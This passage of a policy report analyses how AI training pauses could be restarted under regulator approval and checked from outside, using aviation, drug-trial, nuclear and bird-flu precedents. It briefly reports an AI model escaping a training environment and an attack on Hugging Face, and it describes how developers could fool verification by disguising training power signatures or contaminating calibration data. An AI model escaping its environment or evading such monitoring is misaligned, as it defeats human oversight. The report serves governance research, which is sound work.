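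Boeing then redesigned the software, and the FAA published its proposed requirements in August 2020 for public comment. The final version, issued on 18 November, required airlines to take these steps before flying passengers again:

- Install software that compares two sensors instead of trusting one, and that pilots can always overpower.
- Separate some wiring that could have caused a similar fault.
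- Retrain pilots, including in a simulator.
- Test the sensors and make a test flight on every stored plane.

After the FAA lifted its grounding order, each plane still had to meet the requirements before an airline could return it to service. Applying the same rule to each computing cluster would close the loophole in the earlier example, where a developer tests one cluster and trains on another. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing's employees certify newly built MAX planes on its behalf and inspected each one itself.

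Europe's regulator, EASA, made its own decision. It set four conditions: that it understood the two accidents, had approved Boeing's changes, had completed its own wider review of the design, and was satisfied with pilot training. It cleared the plane on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It also added requirements, such as a temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain precision landings. Because Boeing needed both markets, it could not get the whole fleet flying by persuading the FAA alone.

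The clearance did not cover everything that could go wrong. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place, a fault unrelated to MCAS. The FAA grounded 171 planes and allowed each to fly again after inspection. An AI regulator that cleared a repaired training environment could likewise miss a weakness in how staff respond to alarms.

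### The clinical hold

A drug company must notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, which delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. The FDA can impose a hold if the trial exposes people to unreasonable risk, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. It can also impose a partial hold, which might forbid higher doses but let existing patients continue.

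The FDA explains briefly why it has imposed the hold and must give a fuller written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has submitted a complete response to every problem, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain in writing why it is keeping it. Even if the agency misses that deadline, the trial can't restart until the FDA tells the company it may proceed. The company can ask for a review of the decision.

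A company that pauses voluntarily can still need a regulator's permission to restart. On 6 September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a volunteer in Britain fell ill. British regulators allowed the trial there to resume six days later, but the American trial had to wait until the FDA allowed it to resume on 23 October.

Clinical holds are less useful for informing the public. The FDA generally keeps a company's trial application confidential, so outsiders often learn of a hold only if the company announces it. An AI law that copied the procedure exactly could still let a company restart with the regulator's knowledge but without the public knowing. It would also need to require the agency to publish when each hold starts and ends, and the reasons for it, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker.

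### What an AI regulator would lack

The FDA and the FAA can refuse a restart because companies already need their permission to operate. American AI developers don't need a licence to begin training, so CAISI has no permission to withhold. A law that applied only to pauses would give companies a reason not to announce them. Companies should therefore have to seek clearance after a defined event, such as a model's escape from a training environment, whether or not they call their response a pause.

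An AI regulator would also have less certain evidence. Investigators traced the MAX crashes to a sensor and a piece of software, and pilots could reproduce the fault in a simulator, but the causes of a model's escape are much harder to establish. A clearance would also have to lapse after any major change to the model or its security, and developers make such changes far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

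Aviation and medicine also have more than one regulator, and each can refuse to accept another's decision. For AI, the European Commission could keep a model off the European market, but it could not stop a developer from restarting training in California. A British or European tester could still publish its findings, which would make a careless American approval easier to notice.

### Objections to giving a government the decision

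Governments may not have enough experts to test AI models. mehdielamine asks who is qualified to test them, when the companies building them know most about their design and failures. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that enforcement will be weak if the only capable auditors work for the regulated companies. Even a few developers could overwhelm a small testing agency. If five companies each need four clearances a year, and each clearance occupies a team for three weeks, the work would take one team 60 weeks, eight more than there are in a year.

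A regulator could hire licensed evaluators to run the tests but make the decision itself. Developers would pay for the evaluators through a general fee. The regulator could also place its own staff in the companies permanently, as bank supervisors do, so that they already know the systems when an incident happens. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. While the regulator is understaffed, a restart should wait for its decision, because automatic approval after a deadline would reward companies for overwhelming it.

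Politicians may also interfere. An administration that fears losing a race with China could press a tester to approve a restart, while one that dislikes a company could delay its work for months. CAISI is especially exposed because it is part of a department whose head the president can fire at will. Companies can also apply pressure. In December 2019, FAA administrator Steve Dickson told Boeing that its schedule for returning the MAX to service was unrealistic and that some of its public statements appeared designed to force the agency to act faster. The FAA kept the plane grounded for another 11 months.

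To limit interference, the regulator could publish the restart condition before testing begins, and a named career official could sign a decision explaining how the evidence meets or fails to meet it. A developer could appeal a refusal to a judge, and outsiders could compare an approval with the published test results. Anthropic's draft bill also includes a judge, but here the work would already be stopped when the process begins. A president could still override or replace officials, though the written record would make that interference harder to hide.

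Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his argument that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the officials themselves in line, and that regulating companies with large legal teams lets the established ones shape the rules. The second complaint describes capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX is a warning here too, because the agency had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

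Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would depend on developers for future fees. The regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that every developer pays into. It could also bar its senior testers from joining a developer for two years after they leave. A useful rule in the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Officials would find it harder to protect a favoured company if a foreign tester had access to the same evidence.

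Finally, a tester may never approve a restart. Officials can expect blame if a restart they approve leads to disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary refusal. A developer that expects endless refusals has less reason to report an incident or to pause at all. Some critics would still welcome a permanent stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

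An AI regulator could follow the FDA's approach to clinical holds, in which the agency has to respond by a deadline but its silence does not permit a restart. The regulator could have 30 days from a complete application to approve a restart, approve part of it or list exactly what is still missing. If it missed the deadline, training would stay stopped, but the developer could ask a judge to order a decision within a week, without the judge having to decide whether the model was safe. The regulator could also approve a small, closely monitored run first, so it wouldn't have to choose between a full restart and none.

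## How outsiders could check that training has stopped

A regulator that refuses to approve a restart still has to find out whether the developer has restarted anyway. Suppose a company with three computing clusters announces a pause. It says cluster A is idle, cluster B is serving customers and cluster C is running small safety experiments. An outsider has to check whether those statements are true, whether the three clusters are doing anything else, and whether the company is using a fourth cluster it has not mentioned.

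*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divides the problem in much the same way. It is about states that suspect each other of breaking a treaty. A company that wants people to believe it has paused should be easier to check than a hostile state, because it can let inspectors in.

| Evidence | Who must grant access | How a developer could mislead | Can it tell training from serving customers? | Available now? |
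|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Developer, or cloud provider for rented chips | Delete or mislabel jobs, or start them outside the scheduler | Yes, if the labels are true | Yes |
| Chip inventory | Developer, chip sellers and cloud providers | Leave out rented chips or a partner's chips | No | Yes, but incomplete |
| Power use | Data-centre operator or electricity supplier | Disguise the training run, or spoil the readings used for comparison | Usually, in experiments so far | Meters exist; the analysis needs testing at full scale |
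| Network traffic | Data-centre operator | Encrypt the traffic, or route it around the taps | Potentially | Partial taps need development; full coverage needs new hardware |
| Model checkpoints | Developer | Freeze one copy and train another | Yes, for the copies it hands over | Yes, for simple comparisons |
| Staff interviews | Developer | Coach staff, or confine the secret to a small team | Yes | Yes |
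| Protected whistleblowing | Nobody, though legal protection helps | Intimidate staff or keep them uninformed | Yes | Yes |

### Logs, saved models and chip inventories

A job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, logs which job ran where and for how long. Reading this log is the quickest way to see whether a training run has resumed. But the company keeps the log, and an evaluator can't tell whether someone edited it before the evaluator read it.

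The company could easily make later changes to the log detectable by publishing a hash of it every day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The public can't learn anything about the jobs from the hash, but an evaluator who later sees the log can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the log since that day. The evaluator can't tell from the hash whether the log was true when the company wrote it. The company could also publish a hash of its training schedule every month, which would later help evaluators check whether it had "paused" training it never planned to start.

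Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Training changes a model's weights and serving customers does not, so identical checkpoints from the start and end of a pause show that nobody trained that version of the model in between. The developer may have trained another version, and an evaluator could look for signs of this after the restart. If training resumes on 13 April and a checkpoint from 20 April shows a month's progress, the developer probably kept training during the pause.

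Baker and colleagues suggest re-running random segments of a training run on trusted chips to see whether they reproduce the claimed results. They warn that a developer may be able to fake results that it never computed, so the evaluator would need further tests to catch this.

A chip inventory shows where a company could be training, but not whether it is training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's search for data centres, which targeted large sites, had identified those housing only 15% of the total.

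Ownership records also don't show who is renting a chip. A developer could rent 5,000 chips through a partner and leave them off its inventory, although cloud providers' customer records and the developer's own accounts might reveal the payments. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold.

Satellites can help find large undeclared data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they can have the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

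### What a power meter can show

A large training run usually repeats the same cycle about once a second. The chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could pick up this rhythm. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method needed at least two meter readings a second.

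A developer could disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still detected 87% of runs disguised this way. Almost all of the rest would have stayed hidden even with longer monitoring. In small-scale training, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

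The method detects a regular rhythm, so other software with a similar cycle can trigger a false detection. The simulation also treated small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background, and these jobs together accounted for 10% of the AI workload's peak power. A meter calibrated this way couldn't confirm that a paused company had kept its exempt research below 5%.

Sensors closer to the chips provide more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the model.

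In their hardest test, the researchers hid updates to a small part of a model among ordinary inference. The detector caught this 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time when they added a rule that looked for the update itself. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%. The researchers favour an outside sensor because a chip's own power readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones.

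*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records what permitted work looks like and flags anything that differs. This suits a pause because the evaluator doesn't have to guess how a developer might disguise its training. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

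It also failed when the operator contaminated the calibration recordings used for comparison. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings made it miss one form of hidden training completely, without raising an alarm. An evaluator should therefore make these recordings itself, while it controls every job on the chips.

Both chip-level studies used a single chip, and the facility study used simulated data, so these methods still need a trial in a working data centre. They may also detect reinforcement learning less reliably than pretraining, because a model spends much of reinforcement learning generating attempts at tasks, which loads the chips in a similar way to serving customers. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly covered reinforcement learning and internal use, so a meter might have missed a restart. A meter would be more useful for checking Anthropic's delay to pretraining.

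### Methods that need new equipment

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and each could in principle catch a violation without the others. Whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence rely on people, and governments already use all three. Analog sensors (such as power meters) and network taps are devices outside the chips, and both need more research. The sixth layer uses security features built into the chips.

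Chips that are training a model together constantly exchange data. A network tap could copy a random sample of that data for an evaluator to compare with the company's declared work. Taps between server racks would capture only part of the traffic, and capturing all of it would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key, which would conflict with the purpose of the pause if the company had paused to improve its security.

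Features inside the chips could keep the most detailed log of what each one has run. Existing chips may not be secure enough for an outsider to trust their logs, and replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Hardware that enforces a limit is further from being ready. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that such mechanisms are still largely policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology, but evaluators checking a pause this winter will have to rely on logs, simple meters and people.

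### What employees know

An engineer who works on a model can usually tell, without any sensor, whether it is training. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI publicly credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. A restart would be hard to hide from so many people, though a developer could limit the work to a small, carefully chosen team.

One proposal is to let employees confidentially read some of what their employer has told the verifier, and to give them regular in-person meetings with the verifier. An engineer who reads "no training on Model A since 2 March" and knows it is false can then report that specific lie without explaining how the model works. If everyone attends these meetings, nobody attracts attention by asking for one. Interviewers could also ask 50 people the same narrow question separately and compare their answers.

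These methods cost little, and a company could use them in its next pause. They depend on employees feeling safe to report violations, and California's whistleblower law may not cover reports about a voluntary pause. The methods may also weaken as AI does more of the research. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. If AI agents start and supervise a training run, few people may know about it, although someone still has to run the data centre.

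### How much exempt work is too much

An evaluator who can see every job still needs to know which ones the pause allows. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and pauses for six weeks, or 3.63 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice, a large run might achieve 40% of that. Over the six weeks, the cluster could perform

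100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.63 × 10^6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

If the company exempts 5% for "small-scale research", the allowance is

0.05 × (1.4 × 10^26) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The exemption would allow about a third of that. Leading models now take far more computing than GPT-4 did, so the company couldn't pretrain a new one within the allowance. It could still do a lot of further training on a model it already had.

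Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 5% exemption would allow seven times as many operations as the strictest limit. The proposal with that limit would also cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations, and the exemption would allow 70 runs of that size.

A pause needs a ceiling on the training it still allows, stated as a number of operations. "Small-scale" has no fixed meaning, and a percentage of a company's computing power allows more training as the company adds chips. If the company doubled its chips before the pause, a 5% allowance would double to 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The ceiling should also limit the size of any single run, and runs that continue from one another's checkpoints should count as one. Otherwise, the company could divide a large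 run into 50 small ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published such a number for the work it exempted in 2026.

Checking the ceiling is harder than writing it, and an evaluator would need the job logs as well as the meter. The 5% allowance is equivalent to 5,000 chips working for the whole six weeks, but those chips would perform a quarter more operations in the same time if they reached 50% of their maximum speed instead of 40%. Baker and colleagues caution that outside sensors are best suited to rules that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

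Even a company that stays below the ceiling can recover some of the time it loses in a pause. Small experiments often show researchers how to train a large model more efficiently. If experiments during a six-week pause reduced the computing needed for the next run by 20%, a 15-week run would take 12 weeks, and the company would recover half of the pause. The ceiling limits this but doesn't prevent it, so the company should also say what its exempt experiments are for.

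A stricter rule would remove the research exemption. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside users. An evaluator would then only have to check whether any training was happening, but the rule would also stop safety research that involves training a model.

### Chips that cannot train

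In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would make restarting training physically difficult. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, perhaps for ten years. They would switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training needs. Governments would phase out the older chips, so developers would eventually lack the equipment to restart.

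This would go further than export controls, which, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, provide no way to verify how a buyer uses the chips. In Mint, three of the proposal's authors acknowledge that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips, and warn that companies whose models were already approved could become privileged monopolists. The plan depends on cooperation between the United States and China, and would take far too long to set up to support one company's six-week pause.

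### The nuclear-test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no inspectors at one another's test sites. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests that year, including the largest ever.

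The speed of the Soviet test series suggested long preparation. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* shows that on 7 September American intelligence agencies believed work at the test sites had been under way for many months and Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to test. Time's *The Atom* reported that most experts thought the preparations had taken at least a year. Both judgements came from outsiders after testing had resumed. They don't prove that the Soviet Union always meant to break the moratorium, because a government may prepare in case negotiations fail. The estimate also found that Soviet technical reasons for testing had been increasing, so the gain from restarting had grown during the halt.

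Other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from its shock waves and radioactive debris. Small underground explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and Time reported that some experts suspected the Soviets of having tested underground all along. The moratorium didn't ban preparations for tests or let anyone inspect them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Washington learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels, but the warning left little time to respond.

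The United States was poorly prepared when the Soviet tests began, because the Air Force had disbanded the group that supported its atmospheric tests two weeks earlier, on 16 August 1961. American underground testing resumed within weeks, but atmospheric testing did not resume until April 1962. In October 1961, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*.

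A paused AI developer can prepare in a similar way by collecting data, writing training code and installing new chips, then begin a larger run than it could have managed before the pause. This is cheating only if the pause covers preparations, but it means the pause sets the developer back less than it appears to. The restart would also be harder to notice than a nuclear test, because distant instruments can't detect it.

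Advance notice helps only if it is long enough. The State Department's *Memorandum from Seaborg to the File, August 23* quotes an American promise not to resume testing "without announcing our intention in advance". The promise set no minimum period, so an announcement the evening before would have satisfied it.

### A minimum public log

A developer could publish most of what outsiders need in a short log that it updates weekly and never overwrites. The example below is for an imaginary company that pauses training on Model A for six weeks.

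| Entry | Example | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Training on Model A stopped at 09:00 on 2 March | Outside evaluator, from job logs and power readings |
| Scope | Pretraining and reinforcement learning on Model A and all copies of it, on five clusters, two of them rented | Outside evaluator, from the chip inventory and rental bills |
| Exemptions used | 212 small experiments, the largest using 8 × 10^22 operations | Outside evaluator, who read the code of 40 chosen at random |
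| Computing totals | 5.1 × 10^24 operations on exempt training, out of 7 × 10^24 allowed | Outside evaluator, from job logs |
| Preparations | New training data collected; 8,000 chips installed | Company only |
| Restart | Notice given on 6 April; training resumed on 13 April | Board committee for the decision; outside evaluator for the date |

The last column matters most because it shows which claims someone has checked and which rest only on the company's word. "Company only" is an acceptable entry if it is true. If the company corrects a figure, it should leave the old one visible and date the change. It should also publish the restart entry on the day training resumes.

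If the computing totals were commercially sensitive, the company could publish a range that falls entirely below the ceiling and give the evaluator the exact figures.

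## Whether the length of a pause shows sincerity

Even if outsiders confirm that a developer stopped training for six weeks, they may wonder whether it did so for safety or for publicity. They might take a longer pause as stronger evidence of good intentions. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when this kind of inference is valid, using education as his example. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but if studying is harder for less able people, only the able ones will find a long enough course worth taking. Employers can then infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

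The length of a pause is evidence of sincerity only if waiting is worse, on balance, for an insincere developer than for a sincere one. Idle chips cost both the same, but a sincere developer also values the safety it gains while it waits.

### The longest pause a cynic would copy

Let R be what a developer gains from being believed. For example, Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for a responsible practice. Let c be what the developer loses in each week of the pause, and b the value that a sincere developer places on a week's improvement in safety. A cynic, who cares only about reputation, places no value on that improvement.

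After a pause of T weeks, the cynic is better off by R − cT, so it will copy any pause shorter than R/c weeks. The sincere developer is better off by R − (c − b)T, so it can pause for up to R/(c − b) weeks.

Suppose, for illustration, that R is $600 million, c is $100 million a week and b is $40 million a week. The cynic's limit is 600/100 = 6 weeks, and the sincere developer's is 600/(100 − 40) = 10 weeks.

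| Length of pause | Cynic's net gain | Sincere developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $400 million | $480 million |
| 6 weeks | $0 | $240 million |
| 8 weeks | −$200 million | $120 million |
| 10 weeks | −$400 million | $0 |
| 12 weeks | −$600 million | −$120 million |

Outsiders can distinguish a sincere developer from an insincere one only by a pause of between six and ten weeks. Both developers would accept a two-week pause, so outsiders can't infer motive from it, and neither would accept 12 weeks for these rewards. If b were zero, both would have the same limit, and outsiders couldn't judge sincerity from a pause of any length. If b were at least as large as c, the sincere developer would stay stopped even if nobody believed it was sincere.

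Continuing research during the pause makes waiting cheaper. If research recovers half of each lost week for the cynic, c falls to $50 million and the cynic's limit doubles to 12 weeks, longer than the sincere developer in the table would wait. The sincere developer could use the same exemption, which would raise its own limit to 60 weeks if the safety benefit stayed the same. Either way, a sceptic who doesn't know how much research continued should give no credit for a pause shorter than 12 weeks.

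The calculation also assumes that the developer stays paused for as long as it announced. A cynic that announces an eight-week pause but secretly restarts after two weeks pays $200 million and, if nobody catches it, still collects the full $600 million.

### Eleven days, two weeks and six weeks

At $100 million a week, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have cost about $157 million, its two-week pause in reinforcement learning $200 million, and Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining $600 million. A cynical company would come out ahead by copying either of OpenAI's pauses and would break even by copying Anthropic's.

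But the weekly cost depends heavily on scope. OpenAI's 11-day September pause was much broader than its two-week pause, during which other research and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the broad pause cost $250 million a week and the narrow one $50 million, the September pause would have cost about $393 million and the two-week pause $100 million.

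Amodei judges the length of Anthropic's delay by the gap between competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up almost half of a typical lead. Rivals did not wait, and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

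Amodei adds that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap is now 6 to 7 months, and would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. A slowdown across the American industry might therefore slow China too. But a pause by one company would do little to slow China, because Chinese developers could go on learning from its American rivals.

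Critics reply that Anthropic kept releasing products. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

The releases suggest that the delay cost Anthropic few sales in 2026. But a model that begins pretraining in January instead of November will probably reach customers later too, and outsiders can hardly estimate the resulting loss because they haven't seen the model.

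Anthropic's share price doesn't settle whether the six-week delay was sincere. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) reports a rise of 15.9% by the close. Tech Trenches concluded from the morning's rise that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, while conceding that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The October prospectus had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the price may already have reflected it.

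There is better evidence that the delay set Anthropic back by less than six full weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that continuing smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". If it makes up a third, Anthropic loses four weeks. At that rate, the cynic in the example would copy a pause of up to nine weeks.

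Anthropic would have given up even less by pausing if it had no pretraining due. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. METR's dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October, but they don't show when it would otherwise have started the next one.

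Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that the announcement involved more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Rojas reports that the dozens who moved earlier did so "for the indefinite future". A company that was pausing only for show would want them back as soon as pretraining began. If they are still working on safety a year later, their transfer will be better evidence of sincerity than the six-week delay.

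### Waiting periods for new models

Anthropic's 14-day ban on using a new frontier model for capabilities research delays that research much less than halting training for 14 days would, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old one they do what would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, a delay of about 2.3 days.

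The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would set the same researchers back by 10 to 15 days. A company that trained four such models a year would lose 40 to 60 days, compared with about nine under Anthropic's own rule. These losses grow as models improve. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the researchers would lose half of every waiting period.

Amodei defends waiting periods for their practical effect, not for what they signal. He compares them to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. He argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, The Straits Times reports, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

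Critics could ask why Anthropic accepts only 14 days if it thinks 60 to 90 are needed. A sincere company might answer that it would lose much of its position if it waited longer and rivals did not, and that it wants a law for this reason. A cynical company that had fallen behind would also want a law, since it would hold back whoever was ahead, so the request is weak evidence of motive. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who accuses Anthropic of missing its pretraining schedule and then asking the government to make competitors wait.

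If Congress passed such a law, the public couldn't judge a company's sincerity by whether it obeyed, because every frontier developer would have to wait. The public would also have less need to know whether a company was sincere. Until then, Anthropic could give stronger evidence of its sincerity by adopting the 60-day wait voluntarily.

### Quick repairs and cheap delays

Judging developers by the length of their pauses can penalise the competent ones. Suppose a sincere developer repairs its fault in two weeks. It has no more safety to gain from waiting, so b falls to zero and each further week costs it the full $100 million. To outlast the cynic, it would have to stay paused for more than four extra weeks and waste over $400 million. If the public rewarded only long pauses, developers would also have a reason to work slowly.

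OpenAI's September pause may have been short because the repair was quick. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving research to offline environments. OpenAI had AI agents attack the barriers, so a week of testing might have been more thorough than a month of work by a human team. ANI reports that OpenAI also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting, which was important because staff had been slow to stop the run that caused the pause.

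A company in a hurry could have restarted on the same day with half the repairs done. An outsider would need to examine the repairs and the test results to tell the difference.

A long halt can also require little sacrifice. When OpenAI permanently shut down the prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face, it gave up a model it had never planned to sell. A developer that withholds a finished model from customers loses sales but can still use the model in its own research. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, nearly three times as long as its pretraining delay, but the two lengths can't be compared directly because the delays involved different sacrifices.

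Even a pause that hurts a company may not predict what it will do later. Afterimage, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, did not expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was only a few months away, because before then he would lose trust for very minor gains. But a company that planned to cheat later would also keep every early pause honestly, so that people would believe it when cheating became worthwhile.

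### Fixed, minimum and conditional terms

A pause with a fixed term ends on a set date, whatever has happened by then. One with a minimum term can't end before a set date but may continue after it. One with a conditional term ends only when the developer meets the restart condition, however long that takes.

| Term | Example | What a cynic would do | What could go wrong for a sincere developer |
|---|---|---|---|
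| Fixed | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Choose a length that costs less than R | The date arrives before the work is finished |
| Minimum | Anthropic's delay of "at least six weeks" | Choose a cheap minimum and restart on the first permitted day | It finishes early and has to sit idle |
| Conditional, judged by the developer | OpenAI's largest training run | Declare the condition met | It misjudges its own work |
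| Conditional, judged by an outsider | The restart of the Davis-Besse reactor | Do the work, or look for a loophole in the test | The judge is slow or never satisfied |

A pause of fixed length is the easiest kind for a cynical company to fake because the company knows the cost in advance. It loses that certainty if an outside judge decides when the pause ends. Suppose a repair takes four weeks with a serious effort and 12 weeks with a token one, and each week of the pause costs $100 million. A cynical company that made a token effort would spend $1.2 billion to gain $600 million. A serious effort would cost it $400 million plus the cost of the repairs, so it could still come out ahead. The public would then get a properly repaired system, whatever the company's motive.

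OpenAI used something like conditional terms when it cleared its halted workloads one at a time during the summer. This let safe work restart early without setting a deadline for the rest. But OpenAI decided for itself what to clear, so the arrangement lacked the outside judge that makes conditional terms hard to fake.

OpenAI announced the length of its "two-week pause" only after it ended, so readers could not tell whether the company had planned on two weeks, had needed two weeks to finish the work, or had lost patience after two weeks.

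A date has an advantage over a condition because nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) analyse a simpler version of a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits that would hold until developers reached a safety milestone. In the simpler version, nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this limit would help, though less than other ways of slowing AI, and that it would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

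A developer can combine a minimum term with a condition. The minimum gives people time to find problems that the condition missed, and the condition keeps the pause going if the minimum term ends before the condition is met. Anthropic's pretraining delay has this structure, and Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. If Anthropic extends the delay beyond January at a real disadvantage to itself, the extension will be stronger evidence of sincerity than the original six weeks, because an insincere company that had planned for six weeks would have little reason to accept a seventh.

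### The bird-flu moratorium of 2012

Scientists have also continued a pause past its announced end. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, created altered bird-flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. Critics feared that such a virus could escape or that someone could use the methods to make a weapon. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. They wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss the risks and benefits.

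Sixty days proved far too short, and the end of the halt in effect came to depend on conditions instead of a fixed date. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting that February recommended extending it, and the researchers did not end it until 23 January 2013, by which time they considered that some countries had settled the safety rules for such work. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, were to keep waiting until the US government had set its own conditions, which it did the following month.

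The extra ten months are better evidence of restraint than the original promise, but they may have set back the two leading laboratories less than it appears. Both had finished their main experiments before the halt began and published the results during it. Research on naturally occurring strains also continued. And because governments were still deciding what they would fund, a scientist who restarted early might have lost their grants.

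### The gain-of-function funding pause

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused funding for a wider group of experiments. The length of this pause was conditional from the start, because it was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. The pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories that summer and covered new funding for gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Officials also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily.

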